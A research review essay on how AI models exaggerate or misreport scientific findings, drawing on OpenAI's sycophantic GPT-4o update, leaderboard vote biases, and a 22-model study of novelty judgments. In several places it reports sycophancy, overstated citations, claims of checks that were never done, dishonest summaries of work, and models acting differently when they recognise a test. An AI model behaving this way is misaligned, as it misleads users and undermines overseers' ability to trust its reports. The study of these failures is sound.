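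These averages predicted GPT-5's confidence on similar questions with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On different kinds of questions, the error rose to 0.26. The models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence, so a reader could learn little about a model's confidence from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "it is likely".

Even a perfectly calibrated assistant, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, might not summarize a paper faithfully. If it had learned from other studies that a drug works, it could write that the drug "reduces relapses" when the paper it was summarizing said "may reduce". The claim might be warranted by the other studies, but it would misreport this one.

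Training for faithfulness therefore needs a reward that depends on the source. The simplest way to do this is to give raters and reward models the paper and require them to compare each claim with it. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, which suggests that access to the source can make a large difference. But the answers were about stories, and other parts of the experiment changed at the same time.

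Training could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a summary exaggerates. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing an unwanted behaviour. In the invented example, it is ln 1.5, equal to the advantage raters gave the unhedged version. This penalty would keep the rate of dropped hedges at 20%, and a larger one would reduce it. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

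Penalizing exaggeration during training requires a program that can reliably detect it. The judge that Belem and colleagues used was unreliable for individual sentences, and training would have to score every summary separately. An assistant trained against such a judge could learn to write exaggerations that the judge misses.

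## Newsroom pressures and their counterparts in AI products

In theory, a small preference among raters can make an assistant drop most of its hedges. Formulas and small experiments cannot show whether this happens in the products people use. The evidence from those products, which is mostly observational, includes one company's account of an update that went wrong, millions of votes on AI answers, and changes in how researchers write. It relates to four pressures that also affect health news: pleasing an audience, writing briefly and simply, relying on sources that already overstate their findings, and imitating promotional prose.

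### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Newspapers want people to read their stories, and AI companies want people to like their assistants' answers. OpenAI has described how pursuing approval went wrong in an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

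OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

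OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that pursuing approval can distort a widely used assistant, since the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own training. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. If the explanation is right, a change in what training rewarded was enough, without a jump in capability, to make the assistant less candid.

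Flattery also differs from exaggeration. An assistant could praise a user's business plan and still summarize a clinical trial accurately. The two coincide when the user hopes for a particular result, as when someone who takes a supplement asks whether a new study shows that it works.

### How far users reward agreement

If people consistently preferred agreement, every company that trains on their choices would face the same problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between AI answers: HH-RLHF, from crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from users of a public website; and Community Alignment, from people in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

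| | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was modest and often largest when the user was right, but it sometimes appeared when the answer should have corrected the user. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive may matter more than a general preference for flattery.

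People seem to rate an assistant lower when it disagrees with them more than assistants usually do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% accurate with no special instructions, and 8.7% accurate when told to agree strongly. They then had 398 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions or get feedback on their emails from it. Participants rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The versions designed to be sycophantic did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one.

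In a larger experiment, users slightly disliked extra sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people decide such things as how to invest money or how much to give away, with or without an AI adviser. The ordinary adviser already favoured whatever the person was inclined to do, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported that choice. When the researchers raised the share to 77%, participants found the adviser a little less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

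Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but newer models were no worse. Since 2024, the share of arguments supporting the user's inclination had changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Together, the two experiments suggest that users dislike losing the agreeableness they are used to but do not want more of it. If the same were true of exaggeration in research summaries, companies would have a reason to leave it in place but little reason to increase it. This is only an extrapolation, because no one in either experiment judged a summary of a paper.

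An assistant may also hold back a judgment it gives when asked directly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a test of seven models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models often found the writer at fault when they judged a post independently, but frequently softened or omitted that judgment when they replied to the writer. The difference was statistically significant for all seven models. This reporting gap resembles the one for spin, although here the judgment could displease the person receiving the reply.

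### What people vote for

User-voted leaderboards are the nearest equivalent to a newspaper's readership figures. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes determine each model's rank, which companies can advertise.

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site tried to separate a model's quality from its style. It started from the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, and added terms for style:

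ln(odds that A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is the strength of a model. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists), and each γ measures how much that feature affects the vote. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values before normalizing it. An extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore changes *z* a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens, but very little when it has 500.

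The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for the other three features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If *z* is measured in standard deviations, as is usual after normalization, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model. Some ranks changed considerably once LMSYS adjusted for all four features.

| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjusting for style |
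|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also be better. A worked solution to a math problem, for example, is longer than a bare result and more useful. In such cases, the adjustment would remove some of the credit for quality along with the effect of style.

In a 2025 follow-up, Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, had an AI model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Arena defined a neutral tone as calm, factual and objective, which is also how a careful research summary should sound. However, the votes covered all kinds of requests, including creative writing and jokes, and someone who reasonably prefers enthusiasm in a birthday poem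 might not want it in an account of a drug trial.

For questions that require sources, the results depend on who votes and where. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on assistants that search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). In some of the irrelevant cases, the assistant had inferred a claim that differed subtly from the cited page. Exaggeration can take this form, and the voters did not seem to notice it.

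Voters on scientific questions were more careful. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Length affected their votes less, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. But length still had a large effect on their choices, while the measured difference in content had no significant effect.

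Leaderboards have begun to correct for these biases. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. But Arena stopped adjusting its search rankings for style by default in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Adjusting a ranking also changes only the publicity a company gains from a stylish answer, so developers who train on the raw votes would still be rewarding style.

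In July 2026 Arena measured accuracy directly, using AI agents to check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers. The agents estimated that 87% of the claims in ordinary chat were true. Models that users preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, and most models at the top of the user ranking lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight.

These accuracy scores do not measure faithfulness to a source. Arena's agents checked claims against the web, not against a particular paper, so LLaMA 3.3's sentence about dulaglutide would probably pass. None of these leaderboards has measured whether people prefer an exaggerated summary to a faithful one.

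### Requests for short and simple answers

A journalist who has 300 words to describe a paper must leave out most of its qualifications. An assistant faces a similar limit when a user asks for two sentences in plain language, but the user can remove that limit by asking for more detail.

Votes mostly push the other way, towards length. Chatbot Arena's users favoured longer answers, and *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately made AI judges much better at assessing it, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings. Training on such judgments would encourage an assistant to write longer summaries. These could be more faithful than short ones, because they have room for a trial's dose and duration, or less faithful, because they also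 have room for a sweeping final sentence.

A summary can be short and plain without exaggerating. The dulaglutide trial's result fits into one sentence: "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes." This is about as long as LLaMA 3.3's version, which described the drug as "effective and safe", and no harder to read. It keeps the duration, the comparison and the past tense, and makes no claim about safety. It still leaves out the doses and the lack of an effect on BMI, because a short summary has to omit some details.

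Developers' general rules leave many of these choices open. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists honesty and transparency among its principles. Such principles clearly forbid inventing a result, but they do not settle whether a two-sentence summary should mention a null result or a 26-week limit, and such decisions determine whether a reader gets a balanced impression. An instruction to preserve the source's certainty, like the one Belem and colleagues tested, gives a model clearer guidance.

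There is little direct evidence that the demand for readable answers makes assistants exaggerate. The comparison with newsrooms fits best when a user explicitly asks for a simple version, as in the tests where text rewritten for a child still contained the original spin.

### Sources that already overstate the finding

Journalists often work from a press release without reading the paper. An assistant may have access only to a paper's abstract, because publishers keep many articles behind paywalls and copyright law can restrict their use in training. Thelwall points out that the text available to the model may then omit the paper's caveats.

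Thelwall's ratings of how strongly authors state their main result suggest how much this could matter. The ratings cover eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. Each journal had between 193 and 2,955 articles with ratings for the abstract, discussion and conclusions.

In the six journals where the discussion was the most cautious section, most of the differences between sections were statistically significant. In some journals the conclusions were the strongest part, rather than the abstract. A model that read only the abstract and the conclusions, as hurried human readers often do, could therefore miss the authors' most cautious account of their result.

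Thelwall argues that the AI model's ratings needed no human check because the study was about how a language model interprets an author's certainty. That is a fair defence given that aim, but without a human check, the ratings cannot show whether human readers would notice the same differences. The results also come from one model and one publisher's articles, all with separate discussion and conclusion sections. Only 16% of the humanities articles in the sample had a complete set of ratings.

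Thelwall also warns about a behaviour that the study did not test. Asking an assistant to summarize a paper from its abstract and then from the full text would show whether the missing discussion makes its summaries more confident. Access to the full text would probably help but not solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 5 still overstated about half of its conclusions when it had the full documents, and the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested also broadened the findings of full-length articles.

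The evidence that exaggeration carries over from the source is stronger for human writers than for AI assistants. Press releases about randomized trials nearly always repeated spin that was already in the abstract. The clearest parallel for assistants is that spin survived when models rewrote abstracts in plain language. The main difference is that a journalist on a deadline may have no time to read a 12-page paper, while an assistant with access to it can compare its abstract with its discussion in seconds.

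### Promotional prose

Science writers pick up the conventions of the press releases and abstracts they read, which are often promotional. Language models learn from far more of the same text. If they have learned its promotional style, they may introduce it into papers that researchers draft or polish with assistants, and those papers may then become training data for later models.

The most relevant observational evidence comes from *SciZoom*, which covers 44,946 papers from four machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. *SciZoom* divides the papers at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and counts uses of ten hedges, including "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely", and seven assertive words, including "prove" and "outperform".

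Hedges fell by 22.8% and assertive words by only 0.4%. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so the frequency of hedges fell from roughly one for every three abstracts to one for every four. Hedges declined at both conferences with enough papers from each period to compare, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so a change in the mix of conferences does not explain the drop. Stock phrases also became more common. For example, "Existing methods often" appeared in 10 of the 16,754 earlier abstracts and 174 of the 28,192 later ones, about ten times the rate.

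*SciZoom* argues that a change in research culture should also have made assertive words more common, whereas the loss of hedges alone fits an assistant that removes caution when it polishes a text. The spread of stock phrases makes it more plausible that assistants influenced the writing, but several things weaken the case that they caused the loss of hedges.

Hedging was already declining in *Science* before ChatGPT was released. Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues, which found that hedges became less common across 2,652 articles the journal published between 1997 and 2021. Yao and colleagues attributed the decline to increasingly promotional scientific writing, and the same trend could have continued in machine learning even without AI assistants.

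A rough calculation also suggests that assistants were not the only cause. *SciZoom* cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period and nothing else had changed, assistants would have had to remove nearly every hedge from the abstracts they modified to produce the overall 22.8% fall in hedging. The models that Belem and colleagues tested removed a much smaller share of hedges. Assistants could still account for more of the fall if the share of modified abstracts was much higher in machine learning, especially in 2025, or if researchers copied the new style without using an assistant.

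Dividing the papers at November 2022 is also crude, because researchers adopted assistants gradually. The comparison did not adjust for changes in topic, and the later papers were 48% longer, which may reflect more experiments. If the later papers had stronger evidence, they may have needed fewer hedges. Word counts cannot show whether the missing hedges were needed, because removing a "may" exaggerates a result only if the result is still uncertain. A better test would compare researchers' drafts before and after an assistant edited them, then check whether the evidence justified removing each hedge.

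Even if assistants caused the whole decline, the analogy with a press office would be imperfect. A writer who has spent years on promotional copy may struggle to write any other way, but language models have learned cautious styles as well as promotional ones. A request can be enough to make them switch, as Liao and colleagues found when they asked for text that would hold up under peer review.

### Differences that affect every comparison

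Press offices compete for news coverage, but someone who asks an assistant to summarize a paper has already decided to read the summary. A striking claim is therefore worth less to an AI company, although AI companies still compete for subscribers and leaderboard positions. Press officers may exaggerate because they wrongly expect it to win coverage. Preference training uses raters' actual choices, so it would encourage exaggeration only if raters chose the exaggerated summaries.

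Rereading a source takes an assistant very little effort, but assistants do not always do so, and the agents in Singha Roy and colleagues' study often cited pages they had never opened. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 working sessions in October 2026 and reported that newer generations behaved better overall. But even the leading models sometimes claimed to have done checks they had not done.

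Someone using an assistant can also ask how large the trial was or whether it measured side effects, which a newspaper reader cannot do. But the chat is private, so a misleading summary usually goes unnoticed, whereas a misleading news story may draw a complaint from the scientist and a public correction. A single training decision could also affect more people than any newspaper's style guide, since OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

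AI assistants can also tailor their private answers to the individual. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. A newspaper slants a story for its typical reader, but an assistant with a stored profile could slant the same study differently for a vegan and a cattle farmer. No one has tested whether profiles have this effect on research summaries.

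Finally, developers train assistants under written rules. Anthropic uses a constitution in training, and the version it published in January 2026 generally places ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Such rules can coincide with better practice, as *JAMA*'s instruction against overgeneralization does. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the rule had little effect because the company was not testing whether the model followed it.

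Turning a written value into a reward can also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge convert values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points more common when the criteria emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions. Still, a developer who writes a sensible rule about being supportive could end up rewarding answers that tell people what they want to hear.

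| Pressure on news | Counterpart in AI assistants | Evidence that it affects assistants | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to an audience | User ratings in training, and leaderboards based on votes | Good for flattery and style, but untested for research summaries | A user who asks for a summary is already interested |
| Readability and limited space | Requests for short, plain answers | Weak, and voters tend to prefer longer answers | The user can ask for the missing details |
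| Exaggeration in the source | Reliance on abstracts and other overstated texts | Good that spin survives rewriting, but weak for the effect of seeing only the abstract | An assistant with access can check the full paper in seconds |
| Imitation of promotional prose | Training on abstracts, press releases and advertising | Weak, because it rests mainly on the timing of a decline in hedges | A specific request can produce a more cautious style |

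## Comparisons across models: does exaggeration rise with capability?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared older models with newer ones, so their results cannot show whether capability explains the difference. A more direct test would give many models the same task and measure each one's capability separately, as Zyskind (2026) did with 22 models in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*. Each model had to tell a researcher whether anyone had already studied a question. This differs from summarizing a paper, but the answer still has to describe what earlier papers established, and a model can exaggerate that.

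### Two answers to the same question

Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers accepted by the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new, so the correct answer was that nobody had studied the question yet. When the models searched the literature, Zyskind limited them to papers available before the submission deadline and excluded the paper that answered the question.

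Each model responded twice, in separate sessions. In its ordinary answer, it replied to someone who was about to start a project and wanted to check the literature first. In its forced answer, it had to say YES or NO and estimate the probability that someone had studied the question. Two AI coders then sorted the ordinary answers into three categories:

- **Studied.** The answer says that someone has studied the question.
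- **Open.** The answer says that nobody has, and describes earlier work consistently with that.
- **Hedged.** This covers everything else, including answers that call the question open but describe related work as having done most of it.

For unstudied questions, the reporting gap in percentage points is

gap = (% of forced answers that are NO) − (% of ordinary answers that are open)

One test item was whether earlier research had examined if a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they would share. When forced to choose yes or no, GPT-6 Sol answered NO and put the probability of prior study at 30%. Its ordinary answer was "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

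| Model | Judged unstudied (own search) | Said so plainly (own search) | Judged unstudied (same papers) | Said so plainly (same papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 95% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 95% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 85% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 82% | 38% |

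GPT-6 Astra had the largest gap. After its own search, it classified 39 of the 40 questions as unstudied but made this plain in only 3 answers. In the last two columns, every model used the papers Astra had found, so differences in searching cannot explain the remaining gaps.

The models were much clearer about questions that someone had already studied. When they had the paper with the answer, they reported the earlier study plainly in 88 to 100% of ordinary answers.

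### Exaggerating what earlier papers covered

Zyskind also measured how fully each cited paper answered the question, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers the question). A grade of 3 meant that the paper differed from the question in one core part, such as the method or the outcome. AI coders recorded the grade that an answer implied for a paper, and GPT-6 Astra graded the paper itself without seeing the answer.

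On the conference questions, the models described 43 papers as close matches (grade 3 or 4). For 34 of these papers, the independent grade was 2 or lower, which means the paper differed in several core parts. Those 34 claims are exaggerations because they extend a paper's results to a task, method or outcome that it did not cover. When the models later checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims.

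A larger set of questions shows that the models could usually tell their wrong claims from their correct ones on a second check, rather than just becoming more sceptical. Zyskind started with questions that published papers had answered, then changed one core part, changed two, or moved the question to a distant field. On the questions with the larger changes, Astra, Luna and Sonnet wrongly claimed a close match 138 times. When they checked, they rejected 120 of those claims but kept 230 of the 245 correct claims on the questions with one change. Of the 138 wrong claims, 109 were about the paper that Zyskind had used to build the question, so the models had found the most relevant paper but overstated what it covered.

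### Capability and plain answers

The 22-model comparison used 120 questions: the 40 from the conference, plus 40 studied and 40 unstudied ones from the constructed set. All models got the same papers, and none could search. Zyskind measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public score that combines several benchmarks, and compared it with each result using Spearman correlations. These are +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

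| What Zyskind compared with capability | Models | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of forced answers | 22 | +0.65 | +0.24 to +0.91 |
| Reporting gap | 22 | +0.81 | +0.55 to +0.94 |
| Reporting gap, current models only | 16 | +0.59 | +0.07 to +0.89 |
| Share of plain "open" answers, conference questions | 22 | −0.75 | −0.90 to −0.48 |

The correlation of +0.81 is hard to interpret alone, because the gap widens whenever a model's judgment improves and its ordinary answers stay the same. Suppose two models both give ordinary answers that plainly describe half of the questions as open. If one model classifies 60% of all the questions as unstudied and the other classifies 95%, their gaps are 10 and 45 points, although users would get equally plain answers from both.

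Better judgment does not fully explain the wider gap, because the more capable models also gave fewer plain answers (last row of the table). Given the same papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra both judged 95% of the questions unstudied, but Luna said so plainly for 72% and Astra for 30%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released. Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5.5 gave plain answers more often than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but it also judged more questions correctly, so candour accounts for only part of that difference.

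Less capable models were not necessarily more candid. Some older models had negative gaps, meaning they called questions open in ordinary answers more often than they judged them unstudied when forced to choose. Some of their plain answers were therefore right by luck. The correlation for current models avoids much of this problem because all of them judged at least 91% of the questions correctly (averaging the rates for studied and unstudied questions). But that correlation is weaker, its interval nearly reaches zero, and Zyskind gives no matching figure for plain answers.

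More capable models also recalled more of the papers behind the constructed questions, which might have made them less likely to call a question new. Adjusting for this only lowered the correlation between capability and the gap from +0.81 to +0.78. The correlations do not adjust for answer length, which is another possible explanation. An answer counted as treating the question as open only if everything it said about earlier work was consistent with the question being open, so a longer answer had more chances to fail.

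The intervals may also be too narrow. Zyskind calculated them by resampling the models as if they were independent, but 7 of the 22 belong to the Qwen family and probably share much of their training.

These correlations show that more capable models were less clear about what remained unstudied. Their most important limit is that none of them measures exaggeration of the cited papers. Zyskind found many exaggerated claims about earlier papers, but only in the six frontier systems, and did not report whether such claims became more common as capability increased.

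### Too cautious about what is new

These models overstated earlier work but hedged about the new question. If training had taught them to sound bold, we would expect them to say "nobody has studied this". They may have hedged because "partly studied" is hard to disprove, whereas a single overlooked paper would disprove "nobody has studied this". Zyskind did not test this explanation.

Closely related work did increase hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the question's topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The share of forced answers that were correct fell much less, from 97% to 91%. Hedging fell by about 50 percentage points for each OpenAI model but only 12 for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and it rose slightly for Opus. Anthropic's models remembered most of the missing papers, which may explain the difference.

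Some of the hedging was reasonable. A model that puts the probability of prior study at 30% must answer NO when it has only two options, but a researcher would want to know about the remaining doubt. Astra's average estimate with the shared papers was 25%. But doubt doesn't explain all of the hedging. In the tests on constructed questions, the models put the probability at 10% or less in 210 cases, and in 127 of them the ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

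In Liao and colleagues' study of revision, GPT-6 Astra similarly often weakened authors' claims when asked to prepare text for peer review. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 made the opposite error when expert teams used it for biological research, overestimating how novel minor variations on existing work were. A model may overrate an idea's novelty when helping to develop it but underrate it when checking the idea against the literature.

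### How far to trust the 22-model result

Zyskind used only AI models to classify the answers. The two main coders, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, were not given the name of the model that wrote each answer or told whether the question was really open. They agreed on 87% of answers overall, but on only 78% of answers to the conference questions with supplied papers, the condition that produced the correlation of −0.75. Their agreement also doesn't show that human readers would distinguish "open" from "hedged" in the same way.

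Most of the questions were about machine learning, where many papers differ in only one or two parts. Hedging about novelty might be rarer in a field where fewer papers are so similar. The correct answers also depended on peer reviewers and literature searches, which can miss an earlier study.

The practical harm is uncertain too. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to pursue the project. These models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work 84% of the time when the answer did not plainly call the question open, and 23% of the time when it did. But only one of the 240 answers led a model to recommend dropping the project, and explaining what is new is sensible advice for almost any paper.

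### A correction that did not need a new model

Zyskind then used a fixed template to rebuild each answer from the model's own judgments. The forced answer came first, followed by what the closest paper had left unanswered, according to the model's separate check of that paper. With Astra's original search results, this raised the share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. With the shared papers, the share rose from 52% to 92% across all six models.

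Asking the models to state their judgment first helped much less, raising the share from 52% to 63%. They usually opened with the right judgment, but then described earlier work in a way that made the question sound partly answered.

Changing the question worked better. For 30 unstudied questions from the constructed set, Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed each one and what they had found. The share of plain answers rose from 3% to 80% for Astra and from 47% to 90% for Sonnet. The worst wording, "Is this research question novel?", produced gaps of 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet.

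The same model gave plain answers when someone changed the request or assembled the answer differently, so these improvements show that greater capability does not make the gap unavoidable. The template still repeats any mistake in the model's judgment. Given the shared papers, Fable correctly judged 82% of the conference questions unstudied, so its rebuilt answers were also right 82% of the time. AI readers did not consistently respond better to the rebuilt answers. One pair asked for an explanation of the project's novelty almost as often as before (49%, down from 52%), while another pair asked much less often.

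### Answering instead of declining

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), which predates current assistants, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models often gave wrong answers where earlier ones had declined to answer. The models differed in both size and training, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of either.

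*From Loops to Oops* (2024) isolated the effect of size better by comparing Pythia models, which all had the same training data and procedure. The larger models recalled more facts, but when they ran out, they tended to invent new ones, while the smaller models repeated themselves, which is a more obvious failure. On questions with no correct answer, invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

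A similar pattern still appears in some current models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a small shift of the same kind. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with about the same net score.

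Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how errors build up within an answer. At each position in the text, Chakrabarti compared the probability *p*_M that a model gave to the next token with the probability *p*_O that a stronger model gave to it:

δ = log *p*_M − log *p*_O

If we average over the tokens the model itself might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

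average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first part is systematic disagreement, and the second is how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens. A model's own uncertainty enters only the first part, so it can't be used to detect the second. The second part made up 31% of the total at 1.7 billion parameters and 49% at 14 billion. After a model made something up, its measured uncertainty returned to normal within one token, but the risk of further errors lasted up to 23 times as long.

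Larger models began their answers with better knowledge, but their answers deteriorated more as they went on. If the same happens in summaries, a long summary could contain errors near the end that the model's uncertainty doesn't reveal. But disagreement with a stronger model is different from disagreement with a source, and a model given the paper does not have to rely on memory.

Larger models do not consistently use hedges better either. When Liu and Cohan used a model's hedges on one set of questions to predict its confidence on another, the average error in the Qwen3 family fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. But GPT-5 nano had the same error as the full GPT-5 (0.26), and GPT-5 mini had a lower one (0.19). The improvement in Qwen3 may also be less useful than it seems, because the larger models' confidence varied less from one hedge to another, which makes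 it easier to predict.

### Honesty measures from the developers

System cards, the reports companies publish about a model's tests, contain some of the best evidence that newer, more capable models are more honest. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic used an automated classifier to find episodes in which a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.18%. In a separate audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs it had not received or to falsely report that it had finished a task.

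A test of how honestly models summarize code showed a larger improvement. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's card for those models, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 0.46% in the training episodes, so these rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as dishonest. They are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for estimating how often users receive a false report.

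Several broader results also favour the more capable models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than any previous Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model hallucinated much less and was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also rated its more capable Opus and Mythos models as better aligned overall than Sonnet 5.

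OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra was also less likely to add excessive caveats to answers about sensitive topics. Neither result measures how faithfully Astra reports research, and Astra had the largest gap in Zyskind's tests, so a model can behave better overall while some of its answers remain misleading.

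Not every honesty measure improved. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low. This could affect research summaries when a business customizes the assistant. For example, a supplement seller could instruct an assistant to describe a weak study as proof, and the assistant might comply if it thought the claim was harmless.

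Companies also choose which tests to publish, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which a judge found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36%. According to the post, Anthropic gives little indication of the size or direction of this influence. If models are more careful when they recognize a test, some of the apparent gain in honesty could disappear in ordinary use.

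Even so, the results from the training episodes and the code summaries are evidence that capability can rise without a loss of honesty. They are weaker evidence about exaggeration, because a classifier that looks for clear contradictions will miss a report in which each sentence is true but the overall impression is too favourable.

### When a model reports its own experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes reports of that kind. The authors' research group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

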